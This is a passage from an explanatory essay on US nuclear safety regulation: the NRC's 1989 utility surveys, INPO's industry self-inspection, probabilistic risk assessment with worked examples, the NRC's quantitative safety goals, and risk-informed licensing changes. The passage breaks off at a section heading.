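The interviews are good evidence of what people in the industry believed, because operators and executives met the NRC separately and voiced many of the same concerns. They are also fairly good evidence that utilities gave in to requests, since the people interviewed were describing their own conduct. They are poor evidence that the requests had little safety value, because the companies that made that judgment were paying for the work. A. Bert Davis, who led the survey, also told the commissioners that it was "pretty hard to get examples". He still thought most of the comments were probably right, but the draft report neither endorsed nor rejected them.

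The interviews also cannot show how common a problem was. The NRC had planned to pick "representative" utilities rather than draw them at random, and Davis said his counts were not statistically defensible. If the 13 utilities had been a random sample, a complaint from all of them would have implied, with 95% confidence, that at least about 79% of utilities shared it (0.79^13 ≈ 0.05).

Another worry was that the answers would be coached. Murley and a colleague had asked NUMARC in advance not to organise its members' answers, and NUMARC agreed. Davis noticed only a few prepared performances, including one by an operations manager who came in with his operators and dominated the session. The NRC also had its own expectations. Taylor's plan had listed "inspectors increasing standards for acceptability" among the likely topics, and that complaint appeared in the findings.

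In a companion survey, the NRC questioned its own staff, who had no obvious reason to side with the utilities, and Murley said their answers generally confirmed the broad findings. A second, written survey of all utilities measured the burden on management. As Murley recalled, it suggested that senior managers at the plants spent perhaps 25% of their time responding to outside bodies, but less than half of that, about 10% of their time, responding to the NRC. The rest went to others, including insurers, other government agencies and INPO.

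NUMARC emphasized the similarity between the 1981 and 1989 surveys, but Murley saw two differences. Utilities had complained mostly about new requirements from headquarters in 1981, but complained more about regional inspectors by 1989. They had also described something near a crisis in 1981, while he had heard nobody call the situation in 1989 a crisis.

People outside the industry accused the NRC of doing too little. The General Accounting Office (GAO) reported in 1987 that the agency had identified more safety problems common to several plants in the previous two fiscal years than it had resolved, and that some took ten years or more to resolve. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), listed 76 high-priority improvements that were still missing from one or more of at least 62 plants, although the NRC had declared some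 of the underlying issues "resolved" as early as 1978. One of these issues concerned the emergency sump, which collects water inside the containment building so that pumps can send it back to the core. By POGO's count, the problem had come up four times since the NRC resolved it. POGO was campaigning against the NRC, just as the utilities were lobbying it, but their complaints are compatible, because a regulator can press plants over many small matters and still fail to make sure that they have dealt with a few large ones.

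The NRC's remedies addressed only part of the problem. *Improvement in the NRC regulatory programs* (1992), a conference paper from the agency, describes work on the combined effect of its requirements, the scheduling of inspections, and the training and supervision of inspectors. At the 1990 briefing, NRC staff proposed that utilities rank outstanding requirements by safety value and schedule the work accordingly. The ranking would exclude anything needed for adequate protection or compliance with existing rules. NUMARC objected that this managed the burden but did not establish whether each requirement was justified. Both ranking the requirements and judging whether they were justified depended on a way to compare how much they contributed to safety, which the surveys could not provide.

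### Inspection by the industry

The industry had begun its own remedy, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), before the NRC's action plan. The President's Commission called INPO "recently created" in October 1979, though the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling dates its creation to that December. The later commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, and its description of INPO dates from about 2010.

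INPO is a private non-profit funded by its member utilities, and senior utility executives sit on its board. It evaluates plants against what it calls standards of excellence, which are higher than the minimum set by the NRC's rules. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, and it evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years.

An INPO evaluation took five or six weeks. A team of about 20 spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, then a week or two writing its report and reviewing it with INPO's president. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that one visit. They watched operators handle simulated accidents and looked at how the plant did maintenance, trained people and corrected its mistakes. INPO discouraged box-ticking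 and did not write its reports as checklists. The plant replied with a list of planned corrections, and INPO followed up most closely where performance was poor.

INPO also graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant significant operational problems and led to a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1, and a former executive compared the honour to an Academy Award.

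Utilities had a financial reason to seek good grades from INPO, besides avoiding embarrassment. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charged well-rated sites lower premiums. It could see the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. It also required each company to belong to INPO or show that it had equivalent oversight, though no company had ever tried the second option.

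### Why utilities paid attention

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth study of INPO, describes the success of this self-regulation as surprising. Officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterward, utilities believed that an accident at any plant could ruin all of them, so each had an interest in how the worst of the others performed. In Rees's account, the threat from unsafe utilities brought the industry together and was the main reason self-regulation worked.

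Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation". INPO set out what a responsible operator or manager should do, and utilities then pressured colleagues who fell short. A chief executive who might dismiss an inspector as ignorant of the business found it harder to dismiss people who ran similar plants and might offer to lend staff to help.

INPO still took years to establish its authority, and the oil spill commission regards the dispute over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania as the turning point. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the response of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and sent more inspectors and sharper letters. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's restart plan as seriously flawed, and in 1988 several top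 executives lost their jobs.

All this was easier because the 26 utilities ran a small number of reactor designs at fixed sites and had few technical secrets from one another. The oil spill commission doubted that drilling companies could copy INPO without changes, because they were more numerous and varied and guarded their technology. It also insisted that any such body stay separate from the industry's lobbying organisation.

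### The case against relying on INPO

The most obvious objection is secrecy. With 10 to 15% of grades at 3 or 4, about seven to ten of the 66 sites were below the top two grades, and people living near them had no way to find out. Retire Nine Mile One, a citizens' group, complained to the NRC that an industry body had become the watchdog and eliminated the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review of relations between the NRC and INPO, found that the NRC had occasionally not issued a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the plants privately.

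Secrecy has an advantage, since people may speak more freely about mistakes when the press and the regulators who set electricity prices will not hear of them. The utilities' experience with SALP suggests that publicizing grades gives plants reasons to please their evaluators. But INPO's grades affected insurance premiums and reputations too, so plants had some of the same reasons to please INPO. In the 1989 interviews, utilities generally thought INPO's teams were better planned than the NRC's and more interested in how a plant worked than in particular hardware. An industry's preference for its own inspectors is weak evidence that they are better, and outsiders cannot readily check because the reports are confidential.

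The oil spill commission also recorded criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Rees's argument partly answers this, because utilities that fear one another's accidents have a reason to want strict inspection. That reason is strongest when one plant is visibly worse than the rest, but it is much less help in catching a mistake that everyone shares. Before 1979, for example, evaluators from another plant would probably have shared the widespread fear of overfilling the pressuriser.

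INPO had no legal authority over utilities. At Peach Bottom it pressed the company for years, but the executives lost their jobs only after the NRC closed the plant. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants, so a utility that ignores INPO can expect to hear from the NRC, which has the power to shut down its plants. The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing could supplement government regulation but not replace it.

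A weaker NRC would therefore probably weaken INPO as well. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026), the Center on Global Energy Policy's summary of a roundtable held that February, warned that developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence. It suggested that INPO could publicly support the need for a strong regulator.

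## Estimating accident risk and setting a goal for it

Through the 1980s, utilities and the NRC argued about which requirements were worth the effort, but they had no agreed way to compare them. Engineers already had a method that could help, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA is a model that lists the ways an accident could happen and estimates the likelihood and consequences of each. The result that nuclear regulators use most is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year.

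### How analysts build an estimate

An analyst starts with initiating events, the upsets that force a plant's safety systems to act. Examples include a cracked pipe, a relief valve stuck open, and a failure of the electricity grid. Past experience gives a rough frequency for each, in events per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

The analyst then draws an event tree for each initiating event. The tree lists, in order, what has to go right afterwards, with one branch for success and one for failure at each step. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends with the core either safe or damaged. The analyst calculates the frequency of a sequence by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path.

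Operating records supply some of those probabilities, but an emergency pumping system may never have failed, so there are no failures to count. For such a system the analyst draws a fault tree, working backwards from the failure to the smaller faults that could cause it. If any one of several faults would cause the failure, the analyst adds their probabilities to get roughly the probability of the failure. If two faults must happen together, and neither makes the other more likely, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

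That condition greatly affects the estimate. Suppose two pumps each fail once in every 100 demands. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. But the pumps may have the same faulty bearings, or the same crew may leave valves closed on both lines, as happened at Three Mile Island. When one cause disables both pumps, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose bad parts disable both pumps 5 times in 10,000 demands and closed valves block both 4 times in 10,000. The system then fails about 10 times in 10,000, or once in 1,000, which is ten times the rate we get by multiplying the two pumps' failure rates.

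Human errors enter the tree as probabilities too, and one error can also make another more likely. Operators would hardly ever cut back the emergency water if they knew that coolant was leaking, but they might well do so if they wrongly thought the relief valve was shut and saw a high water level in the pressuriser.

### A small leak, worked through

All the numbers in this example are invented. A relief valve sticks open once in 100 reactor-years. The operators notice nine times out of ten and close the block valve, which stops the leak. One time in ten, they miss it, and the core depends on the emergency pumps, which fail once in 1,000 demands. If the pumps work, there is a 1-in-50 chance that operators who missed the leak cut back the flow for too long.

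| What happens after the valve sticks | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators close the block valve | 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.009 | Safe |
| They miss the leak but leave the pumps running | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.999 × 0.98 | 0.00098 | Safe |
| They miss the leak and cut back the flow | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.999 × 0.02 | 0.00002 | Damaged |
| They miss the leak and the pumps fail | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 | 0.000001 | Damaged |

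The two damaging sequences add up to 0.000021, or about one accident in 48,000 reactor-years.

Now suppose that the largest pipe in the plant breaks once in 100,000 reactor-years, and that the safety systems fail to prevent core damage one time in 100. Large breaks would damage the core once in 10 million reactor-years. A large break is about five times as likely as a stuck valve to lead to core damage, but the valve sticks 1,000 times as often, so stuck valves cause about 200 times as many damaged cores.

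The breakdown also helps in choosing a remedy. A third pump could at best remove the last row of the table, which is less than 5% of the total. A better indicator that reduced missed leaks to one in 100 would remove 90% of the total.

Adding up the frequencies of the damaging sequences for every initiating event gives the plant's core damage frequency. *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), published by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, calls this a Level 1 assessment. At Level 2, analysts estimate how often the containment building would fail and how much radioactive material would escape, and at Level 3 they estimate the harm to people outside. In the example, suppose that in one of every 20 core-damaging accidents the containment fails before the neighbours can leave. Stuck valves would then cause an early release about once in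 a million reactor-years. A neighbour with a 3% chance of dying in such a release would have a yearly risk of death from this cause of about 3 in 100 million.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Before the 1970s, officials had estimates of how bad a reactor accident could be but little idea of how likely one was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory report, which found that a loss of coolant combined with failures of emergency cooling and containment could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

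Ten years later F. R. Farmer, of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, argued that it made no sense to divide accidents into credible and incredible ones. He proposed judging each accident by its frequency and the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, was the first full-scope attempt to estimate both for nuclear plants.

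*PRA* (Apostolakis, 2005), a set of lecture slides on the method's history, compares the study's results with what engineers had believed before. They had seen large pipe breaks as the main threat and had expected core damage about once in 100 million reactor-years, with disastrous consequences. The study's best estimate was once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about once in 3,300. Most of the risk came from small leaks and from "transients", which are upsets such as a loss of water to the steam generators. The likely consequences were much smaller than people had feared. Operators and the support systems that supply power and cooling to the safety equipment both mattered a great deal.

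The best estimate was thus 5,000 times the earlier belief. That comparison may slightly overstate the study's contribution, because the experts polled in 1957 had been less confident, giving a probability of one in a million for an accident in which the containment failed as well.

In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis criticised the study. By Apostolakis's account, the panel could not say whether the estimate for core melts was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. The panel called the report "inscrutable", but it judged the underlying method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, including to reassess existing requirements. On 18 January 1979, ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk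 as reliable.

### Finding A.16

In finding A.16, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island said that the study had analysed the kinds of equipment failures and human errors that occurred in the accident, but that the NRC had not used it systematically in reviewing designs. The Commission said the study had shown that leaks about the size of the one at Three Mile Island were much more likely than the large breaks in the design rules, and could lead to the same consequences. American plants had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years, and the Commission concluded from the study's figures that the country should have expected such an accident within that time.

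The complaint about neglect is sound. The Lewis panel distrusted the study's estimate of total risk and its margins of error, but a regulator did not need a reliable total to learn that small leaks deserved more attention than large breaks. The panel's criticism also came too late to explain most of the neglect, because the NRC had published the study in October 1975.

The arithmetic behind the last claim is harder to reproduce. The study's best estimate for core damage implies an average of 0.02 accidents in 400 reactor-years, and its upper bound implies 0.12. An average of one would require a rate 50 times the best estimate. The claim is more plausible if "an accident like that" means a small leak of this type, whether or not it went on to damage the core. The finding includes no calculation, so it is unclear which the Commission meant.

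### Examining every plant

Utilities began paying for their own PRAs in 1981, starting with the Zion plant in Illinois and Indian Point in New York. Analysts there treated uncertainty much more thoroughly than before. They found that many core-damaging accidents would leave the containment intact, and that fires and earthquakes could contribute significantly to the risk.

In November 1988 the NRC asked every operating company to search its plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. It did not require a PRA for these "individual plant examinations", but by 1995 most companies had done one, of varying quality, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. EPRI reports that all the boiling-water reactors, and more than 90% of the pressurised-water reactors, had an estimated rate below one core-damaging accident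 in 10,000 reactor-years.

Apostolakis considers the methods companies used to estimate core damage generally sound, but has concerns about their treatment of human error, common-cause failures and data. The answer in the leak example depends almost entirely on these kinds of numbers. The companies were also estimating their own risk, so their low totals are less credible than the specific weaknesses they reported.

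The NRC assessed five plants itself and published the final results as *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150. It gave each plant's core damage frequency as a range, which answered, at least in form, the Lewis panel's complaint about understated uncertainty. By then experience had revealed failures that analysts had recognised less well in 1975. The NRC mentioned leaking seals on the main coolant pumps, systems that depended on one another in unexpected ways, and new kinds of common-cause failure. It also found ways for operators to rescue a plant partway through an accident, which lowered some estimates.

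### How safe is safe enough

A risk estimate cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Both official inquiries into Three Mile Island urged the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had already suggested numerical goals in May 1979 and proposed a trial set in 1980. The NRC tested a version for two years from 1983 and adopted its final policy in August 1986.

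The policy sets two qualitative goals. People living near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

Two "quantitative health objectives" define these goals numerically. For an average person within a mile of the plant's boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

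Checking a plant against these objectives requires a Level 3 assessment, which covers weather, evacuation and radiation doses. The NRC therefore works mainly with limits on two events that come earlier in an accident, core damage and a large early release, which is a major escape of radioactive material before the people nearby can evacuate. White (2024) explains in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* how the NRC's staff used an assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia to connect the limits to the objectives. The notation 10⁻⁴ means 1 in 10,000.

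| Step | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Health objective (0.1% of that) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A neighbour's chance of dying if a severe release happens | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Objective divided by that chance | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Working limit per reactor-year, after rounding down | 10⁻⁵ for a large early release | 10⁻⁴ for core damage |

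The staff made cautious assumptions. In the prompt-death column, they treated every large early release as if it were one of the deadliest. In the cancer column, they assumed that every core-damaging accident would also breach the containment. White objects that the release behind the 3% figure made up only 8% of the prompt-death risk at Surry, and that another plant would give different numbers. Another release at Surry was slightly deadlier, at 3.4%, but using that figure gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, still above the working limit.

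The core damage limit predates its derivation from cancer risk. The Advisory Committee proposed a goal of 10⁻⁴ for large-scale fuel melting in 1980, six years before the health objectives were final. The NRC adopted the figure for the 1983 trial, left it out of the 1986 policy, and endorsed it as a benchmark in 1990. The derivation is a check that this convenient round number was strict enough.

The release limit is more closely connected to health, but it was the second attempt at setting one. The 1986 policy had suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, without defining the term. The staff spent several years looking for a definition and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition at that frequency would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The 10⁻⁵ limit on large early releases followed in 1997. Anyone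 drafting a law risks the same problem by choosing a number before defining the event it applies to.

Neither limit is a legal requirement for operating plants, though the NRC later used both in deciding how much a proposed change could add to a plant's risk. In 1990 it judged the estimates too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The Advisory Committee had proposed using the goals to judge the regulations instead. Compliance would still count as presumptive evidence that a plant protected the public, but the NRC would check whether the plants built and run under the regulations met the goals. This addresses the problem found after Three Mile Island directly. An inspector can reasonably use compliance to judge a plant if somebody else is checking, by another measure, that the rules are good enough. The NRC accepted part of the idea and told its staff to consider the goals routinely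 when they developed or reviewed regulations.

### What the goals leave out

The objectives cover only deaths. An accident that emptied several towns for decades could satisfy both if everyone left in time. In 1997 the NRC's staff pointed to the land contaminated by Chernobyl as a major consequence that no goal covered. They later considered a goal for land contamination but recommended against one because the tools for predicting contamination were too weak. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the staff gave the commissioners the option of exploring wider changes, including a policy on property damage outside the plant. The commissioners chose only to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

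Newer research has made this gap more important. According to EPRI, recent studies found that a damaged core would melt more slowly than analysts had assumed, so people would have more time to get away. EPRI calculates that the risk of prompt death from a plant exactly at the limit for large early releases could still be more than 20,000 times below the objective. It suggests that the release limit may not be very meaningful for decisions, though it still favours protecting the containment for defence in depth. EPRI has a strong case if prompt death is the only harm that counts, but the number of deaths is so low partly because people abandon their homes, which is itself one of the worst consequences of a nuclear accident.

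A goal tied to other risks can also move for reasons unrelated to reactors. White found that the American rate of accidental death rose from 5 to 6.8 per 10,000 people between 2016 and 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC had updated its calculations to include them, it would have allowed a higher risk from reactors. The cancer death rate fell from 2 per 1,000 in 1999 to 1.4 in 2022, which would have tightened the objective for cancer deaths by 30%.

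A limit per reactor also doesn't cap the risk from a whole industry, which grows with the number of reactors. A country with 100 reactors, all exactly at the core damage limit, would have a core-damaging accident about once a century.

### Where the estimates are weakest

A PRA can include only the accidents its analysts have thought of. The pump seals in NUREG-1150 show that even a large study can miss or underrate an important failure, and nobody can reliably quantify what is still missing. Defenders of PRA can fairly answer that a fixed list of design-basis accidents leaves out far more, and that analysts overlook ways of rescuing a plant as well as ways of damaging it. However, a precise total can look complete when it is not, so it may reassure readers more than a list would. The Advisory Committee advised using PRA results together with traditional safety reviews, which keep some protection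 in place against accidents missing from the model.

Human error is hard to estimate even in accident sequences that analysts know well. In the leak example, operators who missed the leak cut back the water one time in 50. If the true figure were one in 5, this leak alone would damage a core about twice in 10,000 reactor-years and put the plant over the limit. At one in 500, it would do so about 3 times in a million reactor-years. Few crews have faced such an accident, so there is little evidence for choosing between these figures. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the water because of their training, so an analyst who estimated how often trained people make slips would have got the answer badly wrong.

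The NRC partly addresses this by using the mean of the possible values, which gives weight to the pessimistic ones. If the three figures above were equally likely, the mean would be about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, more than three times the result from the middle figure. Using the mean helps only if the analyst thought to include the pessimistic figure.

The choice of remedy depends much less on which of the three figures is used. With any of them, the better indicator removes 90% of the risk from the leak, while the third pump removes at most a third. Estimates like these are therefore more useful for deciding what to fix first than for proving that a plant's risk is under a limit.

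Poor management is even harder to include in a PRA. The Advisory Committee warned in 1987 that the methods mainly described a plant's design, and asked for a separate objective on how well a company ran the plant. The commissioners agreed that good operation was vital but thought the policy already implied this. They told the staff to treat the quality of operation as a major source of uncertainty. A PRA that used average failure rates would have missed much of what was wrong at Three Mile Island, where neglected equipment was probably less reliable than average.

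External hazards such as earthquakes and floods can disable several safeguards at once. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 10 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If these failures are unrelated, the plant will lose all power about once in 100,000 years. But if a flood cuts the grid and disables both generators once in 1,000 years, flooding will cause a total loss of power 100 times as often as the unrelated failures do. The flood's frequency may be estimated from a few centuries of local records.

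At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the grid connection, the tsunami that followed flooded backup power equipment, and three reactors melted down. If three reactors on one site each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of melting down in a given year, the chance of all three melting down that year would be one in a trillion. If all of that risk came from a single flood that would melt down all three, the chance would be one in 10,000. Each reactor's core damage frequency is the same in both cases, so both could meet the same limit if it applied to each reactor separately.

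Analysts can model external hazards, as they did for Zion and Indian Point in 1981. The plant examinations that began in 1988 covered only faults inside the plant and internal flooding, leaving other hazards to a later round. EPRI's chart of falling core damage frequencies at American plants also counts only internal events, so it shows less about total risk than it seems to.

### Predicted and actual core melts

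By the time of the Fukushima accident, the world's commercial reactors had run for more than 14,000 reactor-years. Five had suffered major core melts, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one melted reactor in 2,800 reactor-years or, counting Fukushima as a single accident, one accident in about 4,700. Both rates are well above the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000 reactor-years and the Reactor Safety Study's best estimate of one in 20,000.

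Because there have been so few accidents, the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. If accidents happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, 14,000 reactor-years would produce 1.4 on average, and three or more about 17% of the time. At one in 20,000, three or more would happen only about 3% of the time, so the record is stronger evidence against the study's estimate, at least as a figure for the whole world. Counting straight after an accident also exaggerates the rate. By the mid-2020s, the total had reached roughly 20,000 reactor-years with no further meltdown. At one in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents over that total would be about 32%.

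Another objection, which has some merit, is that the count mixes plants that have little in common. Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building, and no American estimate was meant to cover it. Fukushima had different hazards and a different regulator. But every accident involves features that other plants lack, so excluding accidents on that basis would eventually leave none to count.

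The operating record is long enough to refute very optimistic estimates of accident risk. If core damage happened only once in 100 million reactor-years, as engineers had once believed, the chance of seeing a case in the first 400 reactor-years would have been about 4 in a million. But the record is too short to confirm that plants meet the goal of less than one case in 10,000 reactor-years. To be 95% confident of that, a regulator would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a case, which would take 100 reactors 300 years. In practice, the regulator has to check the parts of the risk estimate that it can count, such as how often valves stick and pumps fail to start.

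## Sorting and changing requirements by risk

By 1995 most American plants had a PRA of some kind, but the NRC had written most of its requirements without one. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), a policy statement, set out how risk estimates could change those requirements. Staff were to use PRA more in all their work, as far as the methods and data allowed, while still using it to complement the deterministic approach and support defence in depth. They were to use it to reduce "unnecessary conservatism", meaning caution that takes effort but adds little safety, and, where appropriate, to justify new requirements. Estimates were to be as realistic as practicable, with the supporting data open to the public.

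Plants still had to obey every existing rule until the NRC revised it. A utility could ask for a change if its PRA showed that a requirement was pointless.

The NRC received 17 letters on its draft. One writer thought the policy leaned towards deregulation, while another feared that PRA would become an extra layer of regulation. The agency answered that risk estimates could support both tightening and loosening requirements, and it had already used them to write a rule on station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. But adding requirements was harder than relaxing them. To impose a new requirement on existing plants, the staff normally had to show that it would substantially increase protection and that the increase would justify the cost. A utility that wanted a requirement relaxed had only to apply and make its case, and it had a financial reason to do so.

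### Why the NRC says "risk-informed"

In 1995 the NRC still used the term "risk-based" freely for its pilot projects and decisions, but by 1999 it had rejected basing decisions on numerical risk estimates alone.

The difference shows when an estimate makes a safeguard look useless. Suppose a utility wants to spend less on the pumps that spray water inside the containment building after an accident. The sprays do little to prevent core damage, so the core damage frequency hardly changes if they fail. A regulator who considered only that number would approve the request. A risk-informed regulator would also ask what would hold back the radioactive material if the estimate had missed a way for the core to melt.

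Fixed rules are subject to the same uncertainty. The NRC wrote that gaps in knowledge "are not created by PRA, but are often exposed by it". The engineers who wrote the older rules had the same gaps and tried to compensate with large safety margins, without knowing how large they were. The agency also continued to accept calculated probabilities as proof of compliance where a rule sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum radiation dose.

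### Changing the requirements at one plant

The NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.174* (1998) turned the policy into a procedure for utilities that want to change a plant's licensing basis, the body of requirements and commitments under which it holds its licence. A proposed change has to satisfy five principles:

1. It complies with current regulations, unless the utility is openly asking for an exemption or a change of rule.
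2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The utility monitors the effects afterwards.

For the fourth principle, the NRC compares the estimated increase in core damage frequency with three ranges.

| Estimated increase per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
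| Less than 1 in a million | It will consider the request, normally without asking for the plant's total core damage frequency. |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | It will consider the request only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000. |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | It will not normally consider the request. |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to the frequency of large early releases, and a request must meet both sets. A change that clearly reduces both frequencies satisfies the fourth principle without further calculation.

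The NRC acknowledged that, in theory, it could have let utilities drop every measure that was neither needed for adequate protection (the minimum the law requires regardless of cost) nor worth its cost. It allowed only small increases in risk because the estimates were uncertain and because new safety problems kept emerging, even in a mature industry.

### One request, taken through the five principles

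In this invented example, a plant has two backup diesel generators, and its licence allows one to be out of service for three days while the reactor is running. An overhaul takes ten days, so the owner does overhauls when the reactor is shut down for refuelling. The owner now asks to overhaul each generator once a year with the reactor running.

Compliance with the regulations is easy to establish here because the three-day limit is a condition of this plant's licence, which the NRC can amend. A request to remove one generator permanently would have conflicted with the general design criteria, which require backup power to survive a single failure.

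Defence in depth is harder to satisfy because the plant would have only one working generator for 20 days a year. If that generator failed while the grid was down, the plant would lose all its alternating-current power. The owner could promise to keep workers away from the working generator, but the NRC warns against relying too heavily on procedures to make up for weak equipment. Suppose the owner therefore offers to park a temporary generator outside during each overhaul.

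To show that safety margins are sufficient, the owner checks that the remaining permanent generator can power all the equipment the accident analysis assumes it will power, within the engineering codes the NRC has accepted.

The increase in risk comes next. The plant loses grid power once in 10 years, the remaining generator fails once in 100 demands, and the crew fails to restore power in time to save the core in one of every 10 blackouts. Without the temporary generator, the overhauls would add

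20/365 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁶

or 5.5 core-damaging accidents per million reactor-years. (Subtracting the smaller risk the plant already runs during those 20 days makes little difference.) This is in the middle range, so the owner would have to show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000. If the temporary generator starts nine times out of ten, the increase drops to about 0.55 in a million, which is in the lowest range. If one in 20 of these accidents led to a large early release, the temporary generator would also bring the increase in that frequency into its lowest range, from about 2.7 to 0.27 in 10 million.

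Monitoring tests whether the assumptions were right, but it may take a long time to reveal an error. If the permanent generators actually fail once in 20 demands, the overhauls add a risk of about 27 in a million without the temporary generator and 2.7 in a million with it. Even if the owner tests both generators every month, there is about a 29% chance that neither fails a test in the first year (0.95^24 ≈ 0.29). Monitoring is therefore a weak substitute for a second safeguard, at least at a single plant.

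### How firm the limits are

Reviewers do not decide a request on the calculation alone. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.174, Revision 3* (2018) makes the lines between the ranges "intentionally blurry" because the estimates are too approximate to place a request definitively on one side. Reviewers look harder at requests near a line, and a utility may argue that benefits missing from the calculation justify a slightly larger increase in risk. In the example, the owner could point out that both generators would now be available during refuelling. This flexibility is reasonable when the estimates are rough, but it also lets a reviewer who wants to approve a request find reasons to do so. Where the NRC lets utilities approve certain changes themselves, it sets firm limits, and a utility that exceeds them has to go back to the agency.

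Small increases can also add up. Ten changes that each add 0.9 in a million would all be in the lowest range, but together they would add 9 in a million, close to the upper limit for a single request. The NRC therefore expects utilities to track the cumulative effect, and its managers consider the trend at a plant when they review a new request.

A utility can combine several changes so that reductions in risk offset increases, but the NRC restricts these trades. A utility should not accept more risk from fairly likely events, such as a leaking steam generator tube, in return for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. Estimates for rare events are usually less certain, so even if the calculated total stays the same, the plant could be giving up reliable protection for a doubtful improvement.

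The NRC also expected utilities to use the same analysis to find places where requirements should be stricter, "and not just to eliminate requirements the licensee sees as undesirable". But the procedure starts with a utility's request, and the guide does not require utilities to look for such places.

### Too many parts on the list, and some missing

The legal category "safety-related" was a bigger problem than any single requirement. At Three Mile Island, it had excluded both the relief valve and its block valve, each on the grounds that the other existed. It also included much equipment that hardly mattered to safety.

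In 1999 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, the audit agency GAO described a plant whose owner had to operate, maintain and periodically replace about 635 valves and 33 pumps under the NRC's existing regulations. Using a risk-informed approach, the owner judged about 515 of the valves and 12 of the pumps to be low-risk, and also found 25 high-risk components that had not been identified under the existing rules.

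| | Valves | Pumps | Other components | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the existing rules | 635 | 33 | 0 | 668 |
| Low risk | 515 | 12 | 0 | 527 |
| Left on the list | 120 | 21 | 0 | 141 |
| High risk but not singled out before | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| New list | 120 | 21 | 25 | 166 |

About 79% of the 668 items on the old list were low-risk, and the list omitted 25 items that deserved attention, about 15% of all such items. An inspector who confirmed that everything on the list was in perfect order would have learned nothing about those 25.

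The example is persuasive about the old list, but it covers only one plant, and the owner who did the sorting stood to save money from it. "Low risk" also describes each part separately, and the risks add up. If lighter maintenance of each of the 527 parts added only one core-damaging accident per 100 million reactor-years, lighter maintenance of all of them would add more than 5 per million reactor-years.

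### South Texas

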